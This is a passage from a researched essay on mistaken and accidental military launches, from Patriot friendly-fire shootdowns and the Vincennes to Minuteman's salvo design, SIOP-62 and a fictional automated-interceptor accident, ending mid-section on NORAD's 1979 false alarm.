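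The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British board. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the sequence. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board found that the software would have relabelled it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats and spent little time on false alarms.

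The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown that the jet was following its partner home.

Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two kinds of IFF reply, unencrypted Mode 1 and encrypted Mode 4. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment, so it could use only Mode 4. The board suspected that the poor link to headquarters was part of the reason the codes were missing. The Tornado's ground crew had checked its Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit display did not show. The airmen could have followed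 a procedure for flying home with a broken IFF only if they had known theirs was broken.

McCarthy concludes that the battery depended on one source of identification, which failed. Loading the Mode 1 codes might not have helped much, since a power failure could have stopped both kinds of reply. A working data link to headquarters looks like the better safeguard, because others could have told the battery's crew that the jet was friendly even if the jet's own equipment had failed.

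The Tornado flew the published route and height for its return, but the planners who set them had not allowed for the location or range of the Patriot batteries.

In this case the software found, tracked and labelled the object, and people decided to fire. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had acted within the rules and without negligence. That finding is hard to fault on the facts, but it is rather alarming because it means the battery shot down an ally without anyone on the ground breaking a rule.

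### The F/A-18 and the order to ready the launchers

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any Patriot fired. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode while crews put their launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but no launcher was ready to fire at it.

On 2 April 2003 the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" because he wanted them prepared in case he decided to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the launchers' standby status was keeping them from firing, so the system fired once the launchers were ready.

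According to Hawley, the seeker on the PAC-3 interceptor found no missile where the track indicated one, but it did find a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an earlier account that relies partly on anonymous sources, supports the central point. Riggs was a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown. His sources also said that an officer ordered a battery known as Echo to bring its launchers up, and that this automatically launched two missiles. They differed from Hawley on the track, saying that Echo's radar had displayed White's jet itself as a ballistic missile. Nobody is likely to settle this disagreement, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

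The closest case in the public record to the accident feared in missile defence began with an order to ready the launchers. The person who gave the order did not mean for the machine to fire, but it did. The false track led it to the wrong target, but it fired because it did more than the order was meant to allow.

Keeping launchers on standby was a safeguard, but it helped cause the mistaken firing. Readying a launcher is normally only preparation. Because commanders had made standby the only barrier between an automatic system and a shot, the order to leave standby became the order to fire. The officer who had to give it either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. If each shot had required a separate command, the launchers could have been readied without firing.

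#### Warnings before the shot

The crews knew about false tracks. Riggs writes that in Kuwait, before the invasion, a missile symbol appeared on the screens and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

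The track on 2 April looked more convincing than the earlier ones. According to Riggs's sources, its symbol showed that several batteries were following it, and the computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. The operators could have opened another display to check whether the object was moving at missile or aircraft speed, but the interceptors launched before anyone did.

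About 100 miles to the south, another battery in the battalion saw White's flight leader reclassified from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. Riggs reports that this crew had orders to launch, but its officers spent longer examining the data and did not fire. They were further from the supposed threat and had more time.

Officials were less sympathetic to the soldiers than they had been in the Tornado case. They found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the published summary did not say which procedures. Central Command took more than 20 months to release that summary, as Thomas Ricks reported in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. White's father, a former combat pilot, told Ricks that he did not blame the soldiers.

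An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army taught them, and they believed they were shooting at a missile. A reprimand would not have fixed the ambiguous command, which meant "prepare" to the officer but made the machine fire.

### Two shots in eleven, or two flights in 41,000

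American Patriot units fired at eleven targets during the 2003 invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, still judged the missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The panel counted eight of the engagements as definite successes and the ninth as probable, and none of the missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces.

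Both judgements are fair because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, which is more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Suppose the software labelled every missile correctly and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce nine correct missile labels and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be friendly aircraft. Three people died even though the real error rate was lower than this, at roughly one flight in 20,000.

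Telling crews to trust the system was therefore bad advice, even if the system was very accurate. It would have been better advice if many missiles had been arriving and few friendly aircraft had been in the air. The Defense Science Board similarly thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but fitted Iraq poorly, and it wanted operators to have more control.

The panel also said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The members were puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. They mentioned a third accident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

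Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Hawley found that the developers never fully dealt with this problem and that the crews' training, which an Army board described as "rote drills", did not cover it. The Army later changed the software, added more oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the system's labels. Yet when it tested new software in 2006, simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too common. In 2017, Hawley reported similar failures, especially when a test departed from the script.

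The Air Force made the quickest fix after the F/A-18 was lost, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since there is often no time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas.

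### Airliners taken for attackers

The deadliest American case happened on 3 July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Aegis system on the Vincennes measured the aircraft's movements correctly. In a review included in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system "performed as designed". It could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and its makers had never said it could, so people had to do that themselves.

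The crew made several mistakes. One operator picked up an IFF reply associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from a different aircraft. He had pointed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and that area did not follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending when it was actually climbing.

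Crowe found this the most puzzling mistake. Bode and Watts offer a likely explanation. Aegis had first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 to match the number used by another American ship. The old number went to a US Navy jet coming in to land on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have read the altitude of the descending jet instead of the airliner's.

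The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to act after learning of the possible threat. The aircraft was coming straight towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. Crowe doubted that correct information would have changed the result, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", the crew's default for an unknown object near the ship, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably, and put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle.

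The case of the frigate USS Sides complicates this argument. The Sides had the same radar data, and its captain decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. But unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gunfight. As with the two Patriot batteries in 2003, the crew under less pressure made the better decision from much the same information.

The first public account of the disaster repeated some of the crew's errors. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that August that the investigation had found it was climbing and inside the corridor. If a government can get such basic facts wrong afterwards, another country trying to interpret a launch as it happens has little chance of being told the truth in time.

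Iran made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. Its forces had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq hours earlier and were expecting retaliation when an air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the operator mistook the Boeing 737 for a cruise missile after warnings over the defence network that such missiles were on their way.

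The unit had a Tor-M1, a vehicle-mounted short-range system that usually works without a connection to the wider radar network. Bode and Watts report that the operator tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the data. Iranian leaders blamed human error, which is true but incomplete. The operator was isolated, had been told to expect missiles and had almost no time, roughly like the Patriot crew in Kuwait.

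### Accidents with the Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles. It can search for a target, track it and fire by itself. Two accidents in exercises show how such a gun can hit something other than its target.

On 11 October 1989, off the coast of Virginia, fire from a Phalanx gun on the USS El Paso struck another American ship, the USS Iwo Jima. It killed the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and hit a second sailor. The usual explanation is that the gun shot down a target drone and then, without switching to a new target, kept firing at the falling wreckage while the Iwo Jima was in the line of fire. The Navy's first statement confirmed only that projectiles or shrapnel from the gun had hit the two men.

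The second accident happened on 4 June 1996, about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. A US Navy A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri to shoot at, and the destroyer's Phalanx shot down the Intruder instead. Both aviators ejected, and the Yuugiri rescued them.

A jet and the target it is towing are in different positions but have nearly the same speed, height and heading, so a rule based on those three cannot separate them. In the incident described in TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the target was made of material that reflects radar well, which should have made it easier to lock on to, but the ship's crew still targeted the jet. Officials disagreed about the length of the cable, with one account putting the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet and another putting it at 100 metres. The gun fired 3,000 rounds a minute, which left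 little time to correct a mistake.

The day after the downing, The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official suspected a mechanical problem. The paper's later article, *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), reported that the Japanese investigation blamed the gunnery officer and the captain. People had decided when the gun could fire and what would be in front of it.

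### Jets lost in 2024 and 2026

These accidents still happen despite better radars and computers. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet came from the USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier the cruiser was escorting. Both aviators ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement quoted by Michael Fabey of Janes, a defence publisher.

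According to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), the Gettysburg mistook the jet for a missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement whose attacks the American force was there to stop. The Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, and the Navy had had 36 years to learn from the Vincennes disaster.

TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* covers the Navy's inquiry into the shootdown and others into the same deployment. In less than five months, the Truman also collided with a cargo ship and lost two more Super Hornets, one that fell off the deck and one that ran off it while landing. These accidents suggest that the force had problems beyond its missile-defence software.

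On 1 March 2026, a day into the war with Iran, three American F-15s were shot down over Kuwait within minutes. Nobody died. The United States and Kuwait both accepted that it was friendly fire, but early accounts differed on who had fired. New Lines reported on 5 March that most people suspected a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, while anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The official inquiry was still under way.

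If a fighter pilot shot down the F-15s, the accident has little bearing on automated missile defence. If a Patriot battery did, it would be the clearest case of a battery repeating an identification error on several aircraft in one incident. A fault or an oversight on the ground would then be a more likely cause than failed IFF transponders on the aircraft, because one transponder can fail, as the Tornado's did, but three failing together would be a strange coincidence.

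### Why the errors stayed small

Except in Kuwait, none of these accidents destroyed more than one aircraft. Losing one aircraft could still kill hundreds of people, as it did over the Strait of Hormuz, but the error did not spread from one target to dozens.

An air defence system's mistakes are limited mainly because it needs a track before it can fire. If it mistakes a jet for a missile, it has one wrong target, and the track should end when the jet falls. A badly stored order can cover 40 sites at once because all 40 are already in a database, whereas aircraft have to appear one at a time and each has to fit the description of a threat.

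False tracks weaken that limit, because interference can create several at once without any aircraft. According to Riggs, Echo Battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once the day after White's death. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Sources told Riggs that the tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If the launchers had been ready and the battery had been in automatic mode, the same tracks could have led to a series of launches.

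Connecting an isolated battery to more radars might well have saved the Tornado, but it could also make a false track more believable. Echo's crew trusted the symbol on 2 April partly because it showed that other batteries were tracking the same missile. Agreement between radars is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and radars affected by the same interference may well do so. A network that sends every track to every launcher would then send these false tracks too.

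A battery can fire only the interceptors loaded on its launchers. If Echo Battery had fired at all fifteen tracks, it might have killed many friendly pilots over Iraq, but its crew would then have had to reload before firing again.

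## Weapons and war plans that allowed no small attack

An order can destroy many cities even if everybody reads it correctly and every target is genuine, because the weapon or the war plan may not allow a smaller attack. If a president wants to fire one missile but the equipment can only fire 50 at a time, the choice is between 50 and none.

In 1961 the United States had this problem with both a new missile and its nuclear war plan. The Air Force was about to deploy Minuteman, a nuclear missile that it could launch only in groups of 50. The armed forces had also just adopted a single war plan that they meant to carry out as a whole. Officers had reasons for both, some of them good.

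### Fifty missiles at a time

A Minuteman missile could sit in an underground silo for months and launch at a couple of minutes' notice. Each carried a warhead of roughly a megaton, nearly 70 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Air Force planned to have 600 of the missiles in 12 squadrons.

John Rubel, a senior Pentagon research official, wrote to the Air Force about the missile in November 1960, and Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, took up the missile's lack of flexibility the following April. That summer the Air Force asked a committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by James Fletcher, who later ran NASA, to examine the system. The committee's report of 27 September 1961 is in a declassified file, the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee*.

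Each squadron had five control centres, and each centre was responsible for ten silos. About 1,000 wires ran from every centre into a network that linked all 50 missiles. The committee compared the arrangement to one big digital computer. When a crew sent a launch order, the silos relayed it to one another, so the order could reach the entire squadron even if an attack had cut many of the cables.

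A Minuteman crew could test a single missile, because a test message included the missile's address. The designers never included an address in launch messages, and every silo that received a valid launch message acted on it. In the invented example of the 40 launcher sites, by contrast, a program lost the number that would have limited the attack to one site.

The crew could launch only all 50 missiles, either together in a salvo or in a "ripple", in which each launched after a preset delay of up to half an hour. Each missile had one stored target, and changing it could require sending people to the silo to turn the missile on its support.

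Commanders could still hold back whole squadrons. With 12 squadrons, that gave them 4,095 possible attacks, but the smallest of these used 50 missiles.

### The case for launching together

The best argument for a massed launch was that launching everything quickly saved the most missiles, since an enemy could destroy a missile in its silo but not one that had already left. The Air Force wanted each missile to launch within two minutes of the alert signal for the same reason. After a nuclear attack, crews in scattered bunkers might also be unable to coordinate anything more complicated than a massed launch.

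A massed launch could also overwhelm an enemy's missile defences, which can handle only a limited number of warheads at once. To overwhelm a system like Nike-Zeus, an American defence then in development, the warheads had to arrive within 30 seconds of one another.

That argument supports firing many missiles at one defended target, but it gives little reason to fire 50 missiles at 50 different places. The Fletcher committee thought a selected salvo against a single defence was probably the best use of a massed launch. It accepted that salvos were useful enough to keep, but pointed out that a salvo is a special case of selective launch, since a system that can launch one missile can also launch 50.

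The committee wanted selective launch mainly because any conflict might grow into a full nuclear exchange. Both sides had kept the Korean War limited without a formal agreement, and they might do the same in a nuclear war if they had the means to fight a small one.

But the committee also saw that more choice could make decisions harder. The command network above the squadrons sent only war plans that staff had prepared in advance. It was unclear how a leader could choose sensibly among many new combinations of missiles and targets in a few minutes.

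### Why tiny probabilities gave little comfort

The Air Force required the calculated probability of an accidental launch over ten years to be extremely low. The committee gave such figures little weight because they covered only the failures engineers had thought of. It thought the engineers were much more likely to have missed the worst one.

Suppose the engineers calculate a risk of one in a trillion, but there is one chance in a thousand that they have overlooked a fault, and such a fault would have a one in a hundred chance of causing a launch. The possible fault then adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten million times the calculated figure. Making the known parts even more reliable would hardly change the total.

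The calculations also assumed that failures were independent. If each of two officers has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly trying to launch, multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance that both will. But a convincing false alarm could mislead both officers at once, and then the real risk might be close to one in a thousand. The committee noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in spurts, which suggests that people in similar circumstances do not act independently.

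The Pentagon's safety directive for nuclear weapons, issued in June 1960, dealt mostly with human error and simple mechanical failures. In Minuteman, a machine did much of the work those rules governed. Commanders can change a procedure for people fairly quickly, but the committee thought changes to the machinery needed about three years' notice. A safety review shortly before deployment would therefore come too late to fix much.

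The Fletcher committee also questioned the rule that two people must take part in any critical step. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, used this rule for almost everything involving nuclear weapons. The committee thought two people were too few for Minuteman because a failure could launch 50 missiles at once.

The Air Force also could not rule out an accidental launch by testing. The committee's engineers wrote that the only effective test would be "600 poised missiles scattered about the north-central portions of the United States". They added that major accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, when people remove some of the safeguards. They judged the risk of accidentally launching one missile unacceptable, and the risk of accidentally launching a whole squadron lower but still uncomfortably high.

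### A cancelled launch that stayed half ready

An immediate launch normally required orders from two control centres. If one centre sent an order by mistake, another could send an "inhibit" command to stop it. But this command did not erase the first order, so a single order from a different centre would then launch all 50 of the squadron's missiles.

The designers let a second launch order override an inhibit command. If the command could block every later launch, a spy or a disloyal officer could use it to disarm the squadron during a war.

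The squadron was therefore least safe just after a mistake. Crews who had seen a launch order and then its cancellation would be tense and expecting a real order, and the committee thought they would be "quite trigger happy". Some control centres might not know that the missiles were primed. Someone had to act at each silo to return the squadron to normal.

This resembles the Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003. Automatic mode had already removed one barrier to firing, and an order to ready the launchers removed the last. At both Minuteman and Patriot sites, the weapons appeared to be in a routine state when little remained to be done before launch.

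### A switch for every missile

The Fletcher committee first considered stationing people next to every silo to keep the power to the missile's igniter and silo door switched off until they received a proper order. This would have given the system a safeguard outside its own wiring, but the Air Force estimated that staffing 600 silos day and night would double the missile's operating cost over five years.

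The committee settled for remote switches. Each control centre would have ten, one per missile, which would use a different network from the one carrying the launch order. A launch order would not start a missile until the crew had enabled it. The switches also made selective launch possible, since a crew could enable one missile and leave the rest disabled.

| | Original design | Committee's recommendation |
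|---|---|---|
| Smallest launch | 50 missiles | 1 missile |
| Targets stored in each missile | 1 | 2 at first, later 6 |
| Separate enabling step | None | One switch per missile |
| After a cancelled launch | Stays primed until someone acts at each silo | Resets itself after a delay |

The switches would also let a crew interrupt a ripple launch. The committee wanted this in case word came that the war plan was wrong, or that the first missile or two had been launched by accident. The original design spread the launches out with a half-hour delay but gave nobody a good way to use that time.

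The new safeguard had a large exception, because the missile would become enabled automatically if the cable carrying the enabling signal broke. Otherwise, one explosion near a control centre could have disabled ten missiles, which the engineers considered too great a loss in wartime. A broken cable could not launch a missile by itself, but it removed the extra protection, even if the break happened in peacetime.

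The engineers found that this was the cheapest and quickest of the improvements they compared. The wider committee thought the Air Force could have included all its safety features two or three years earlier if the right people had seen the plans. By December 1961, officers were exchanging messages about how the changes would affect the schedule.

The U.S. Air Force file also includes a warning about the months between the first missile's arrival and the completion of its squadron, when several safety rules would not yet apply. The first Minutemen went on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. That year's crew manual warned that after one type of alarm, about half the conditions for a launch had been met, and one more error could start a countdown.

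### SIOP-62 and its fourteen options

Better switches help only if the war plan includes attacks that use them. In April 1961 the United States put into effect its first unified nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. It combined the bombers and missiles of commands that had often unknowingly planned to hit the same targets.

General Nathan Twining, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had called for such a plan in 1959. He wanted nuclear operations "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible", with little need for communication once war began, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. By "automatic" he mostly meant that crews would carry out assignments that staff had fixed months before.

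On 13 September 1961 Twining's successor, General Lyman Lemnitzer, described the finished plan to President John F. Kennedy. The plan contained 14 options, according to the text of his briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), but they differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare.

Option 1 used the 1,004 bombers and missiles on constant alert, which carried 1,685 nuclear weapons. Option 14 assumed at least 14 hours of preparation and used 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons. The options in between added forces as crews made them ready. A president with more time to decide would therefore have had a larger attack to order.

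The full plan had 1,060 aim points covering 3,729 installations, which planners chose from more than 80,000 candidates. About 800 of the aim points were military. The target list also included 151 urban-industrial targets, and the National Security Archive reports that the alert force alone would have struck 130 of them.

The plan did have some flexibility. The president could order it as retaliation or as a pre-emptive attack, and could hold back strikes on the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe, except those on air defences. Lemnitzer said the president could also rule out direct attacks on cities, but he warned of "grave risks" in carrying out only part of the plan. There was also no effective way to rework the plan quickly once the order had gone out.

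Eight days before the briefing, the White House aide Carl Kaysen objected in a memo, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), that SIOP-62 was essentially a response to an attack on the United States. The country was then in a crisis over Berlin, where a war might start with a clash between soldiers, and the plan had no nuclear response on that scale.

#### China

The plan treated the Soviet Union, China and their allies as one bloc. The National Security Archive notes that China would have been attacked even if it had taken no part in the war. In questions he prepared that September, Kennedy asked about leaving out China, cities and Eastern Europe.

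General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, had raised the same problem when senior officials reviewed the plan. He asked General Thomas Power, whose Strategic Air Command had led the planning, whether the United States could spare China if China was not fighting. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that killing millions of Chinese people when it wasn't even their war was not the American way.

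This exchange comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's account, which the National Security Archive summarises. Shoup made the same point more formally in a written objection, which survives. He wanted routine ways to withhold attacks and thought the existing ones too weak.

The inclusion of China was an unusual scope error because it came from the plan itself, not from a mistyped country or a field lost in a transfer. The planners had put two countries in one package, so a president who ordered an attack on one would have ordered an attack on both unless somebody remembered to exclude the other.

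### Several bombs for every target

The attack was so large partly because, for each of 202 aim points, planners wanted a 97% chance that at least one weapon would arrive.

If each weapon has a probability *p* of arriving, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons arrives is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose each has a 60% chance. One weapon then fails 40% of the time, but four all fail only 2.6% of the time, which meets the 97% standard. However, an average of 2.4 of the four would arrive, and there is an 82% chance of at least two explosions at a target that needed one.

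McNamara noticed this when he visited the planners in February 1961, and worried about the fallout. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told him that raising the required probability of severe damage from 90% to 99% would double the force needed. The formula gives the same result, because if one set of weapons fails one time in ten, two such sets will both fail only one time in a hundred.

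The planners also defined damage narrowly, counting blast but not fire or radiation, and ignoring damage from weapons that missed. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, pointed out that misses would also "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". By the planners' standards, destroying a city like Nagasaki required three 80-kiloton weapons, which together had 11 times the power of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

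President Dwight Eisenhower had approved the plan's basic approach and insisted that the first strike be simultaneous and fully integrated. After his science adviser reported on the resulting plan, Eisenhower told an aide that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He left office soon afterwards without changing it.

### Rubel's and Ellsberg's accounts

Rubel, who had questioned Minuteman's design, also attended a briefing on SIOP-62 in late 1960. He later compared it to the Wannsee Conference of 1942, where Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, as Eurasia Review's *The Nuclear Plan To Decapitate Russia And China (And The Planet)* recounts. He was disturbed by how calmly competent people discussed killing on that scale.

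In the spring of 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a consultant on nuclear command. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls drafting a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in Kennedy's name: how many people would the war plans kill in the Soviet Union and China? He expected the Chiefs to have no answer, which would have helped McNamara press for changes.

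They promptly replied with a graph showing 275 million deaths within hours, rising to 325 million after six months. In a second answer, they added about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps 100 million from fallout in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and another 100 million in mostly neutral countries nearby. The total was roughly 600 million, not counting anyone killed by Soviet weapons.

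Other estimates are lower than Ellsberg's 325 million, partly because his included deaths over six months. Kaplan found estimates of 175 million deaths from the alert force and 285 million from the full force. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (Unredacted, 2011) adds 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, for a total of about 214 million. Ellsberg's figure for the first hours, 275 million, is slightly below Kaplan's for the full force but well above the other two totals, which may rest on smaller forces or different assumptions. Ellsberg thinks all the estimates were much too low because the planners ignored fire, which could have doubled the deaths.

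Both men wrote decades later and had come to detest the plan, so their recollections of mood and motive deserve some caution. But the documents support their main points that the plan was enormous, that its parts were hard to separate, and that it included China whether or not China was at war.

Ellsberg had also studied how such a plan might be set off by mistake. He writes that Eisenhower secretly allowed regional commanders to begin nuclear operations in a crisis if they lost contact with Washington. The commander in the Pacific had passed similar authority further down. Communications between Washington and Hawaii, and between Hawaii and the western Pacific, each failed about once a day. A failure during a crisis could therefore have left the decision to an officer who knew little of what was happening elsewhere and whose plans were written for a general war.

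### The Joint Chiefs' defence of the plan

Lemnitzer told Kennedy that the parts of the plan depended on one another. The first weapons would destroy air defences along the bombers' routes so that later bombers could fly through the gaps. If the president cancelled some of the early strikes, crews heading for other targets might not survive. Forces held back on the ground might not survive either. A country that had just suffered a nuclear attack would also need simple orders.

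These arguments are strong when a country has already lost its capital and most of its communications. They are much weaker in a crisis where both are intact, which is when an accident or a small clash is most likely to call for a small response. They also applied mainly to bombers, because a ballistic missile does not need its route cleared of fighters.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also argued that many military targets were close to cities and that nuclear weapons would spread fallout over both. An attack on military targets alone would still kill many millions of people, and Soviet leaders might not be able to tell it from an attack on everything, even if the Americans told them it was limited. Later reforms have never fully answered this objection.

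Lemnitzer gave this as a reason against smaller attacks, but it is a better reason to make them very small. Removing the cities from a list of 1,060 aim points would still leave hundreds of nuclear explosions, and the people under attack would be unlikely to see that as restraint.

### Limited options since then

The Kennedy administration pressed for more options, and the next plan, SIOP-63, allowed the president to spare some targets or strike only military ones. One insider later called the plan "five choices for massive retaliation". According to the National Security Archive, the war plan's basic structure changed little until the late 1970s, after the Nixon and Carter administrations had pushed for limited nuclear options.

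Those options allowed a smaller attack, but some were still very large. Studies by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found that fallout from even the most precise strike on Russia's nuclear forces would kill civilians over a wide area. The plan also kept a launch-on-warning option despite objections from officials, which the National Security Archive describes in *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019).

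The military eventually renamed the SIOP OPLAN 8044 (Burr, 2007, *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories*), and the name has changed again since. The Air Force still organises Minuteman missiles in squadrons of 50, but it can now aim and launch them individually. Today's missiles also have additional enabling steps and locks.

In 2013 the Pentagon told Congress that its nuclear plans would not intentionally target civilians and would seek to limit harm to them. It has not published how many options the president has, which targets each would hit or how many weapons the smallest would use.

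In February 2020 the Pentagon announced one smaller option, a low-yield warhead that the Navy had put on some of its submarine missiles. Lemnitzer's objection applies here too, because a radar operator watching such a missile rise cannot tell which warhead it carries.

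## How a defensive launch could bring a nuclear reply

Early in its flight, an interceptor looks much like a nuclear missile because both are rockets rising from another country. If a radar crew mistook an interceptor for a nuclear missile, their commanders might fire back at cities.

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a fictional accident involving Global Eye, a US military system that searches sensor data for missile launches. If its algorithms reach a high enough confidence level, the system fires interceptors by itself, because a delay of seconds can mean a miss. In the story, unusual weather over the Bering Strait, between Alaska and Russia, causes a glare on the horizon, which Global Eye mistakes for a series of launches. It fires, and a Chinese early-warning radar detects the interceptors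 as they reach the stratosphere. Chinese commanders believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike.

Arnold and Toner based their fictional story on real events, including the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, when an officer named Stanislav Petrov doubted a satellite warning of American missiles.

For the accident to happen, four things must be true:

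- A false detection launches interceptors.
- The opponent's radars or satellites detect them.
- The opponent's officers take them for an attack.
- The opponent's leaders reply before they learn the truth.

### From a glare to a launch

Glare is a realistic problem for American warning satellites, which find missiles by the infrared light from their exhaust. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops can drown out that light. *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022), a set of lecture slides by an MIT missile specialist, explains how the Defense Support Program satellites, first used in the early 1970s, deal with this. Each satellite has thousands of detectors, each covering such a small area that it collects little reflected sunlight. The satellite rescans the same area every ten seconds, and computers on the ground check whether the bright spots move as a missile's would.

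A glare that stayed in one place would fail that check. A system that had learned to recognise launches from examples might have no such check unless its designers added one. Its training examples might also not have included that kind of weather, which is the weakness Arnold and Toner wanted to illustrate.

The United States now has 44 interceptors to defend it against long-range missiles, 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four in California. These also need radar tracking. The policy scholars Sankaran and Fetter explain that radars follow an incoming missile after its engine burns out and guide each interceptor to a predicted meeting point. A glare leaves no radar track, so the system could not calculate a meeting point.

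People also have to approve the shot. Soldiers at Fort Greely fire on permission relayed from a brigade in Colorado, according to Kimmons's *Fort Greely Stands Firm in Face of North Korean Threat*.

The interceptors that Golden Dome would put in orbit come closer to the story. They would have so little time to hit a rising missile that they may have to rely mainly on satellites and fire without anyone's approval, so the designers will need to be very sure that the system won't mistake glare for a missile. Horowitz (2026) warns that people tend to overrate a new technology and become less likely to look for its errors.

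### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre saw the same display. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

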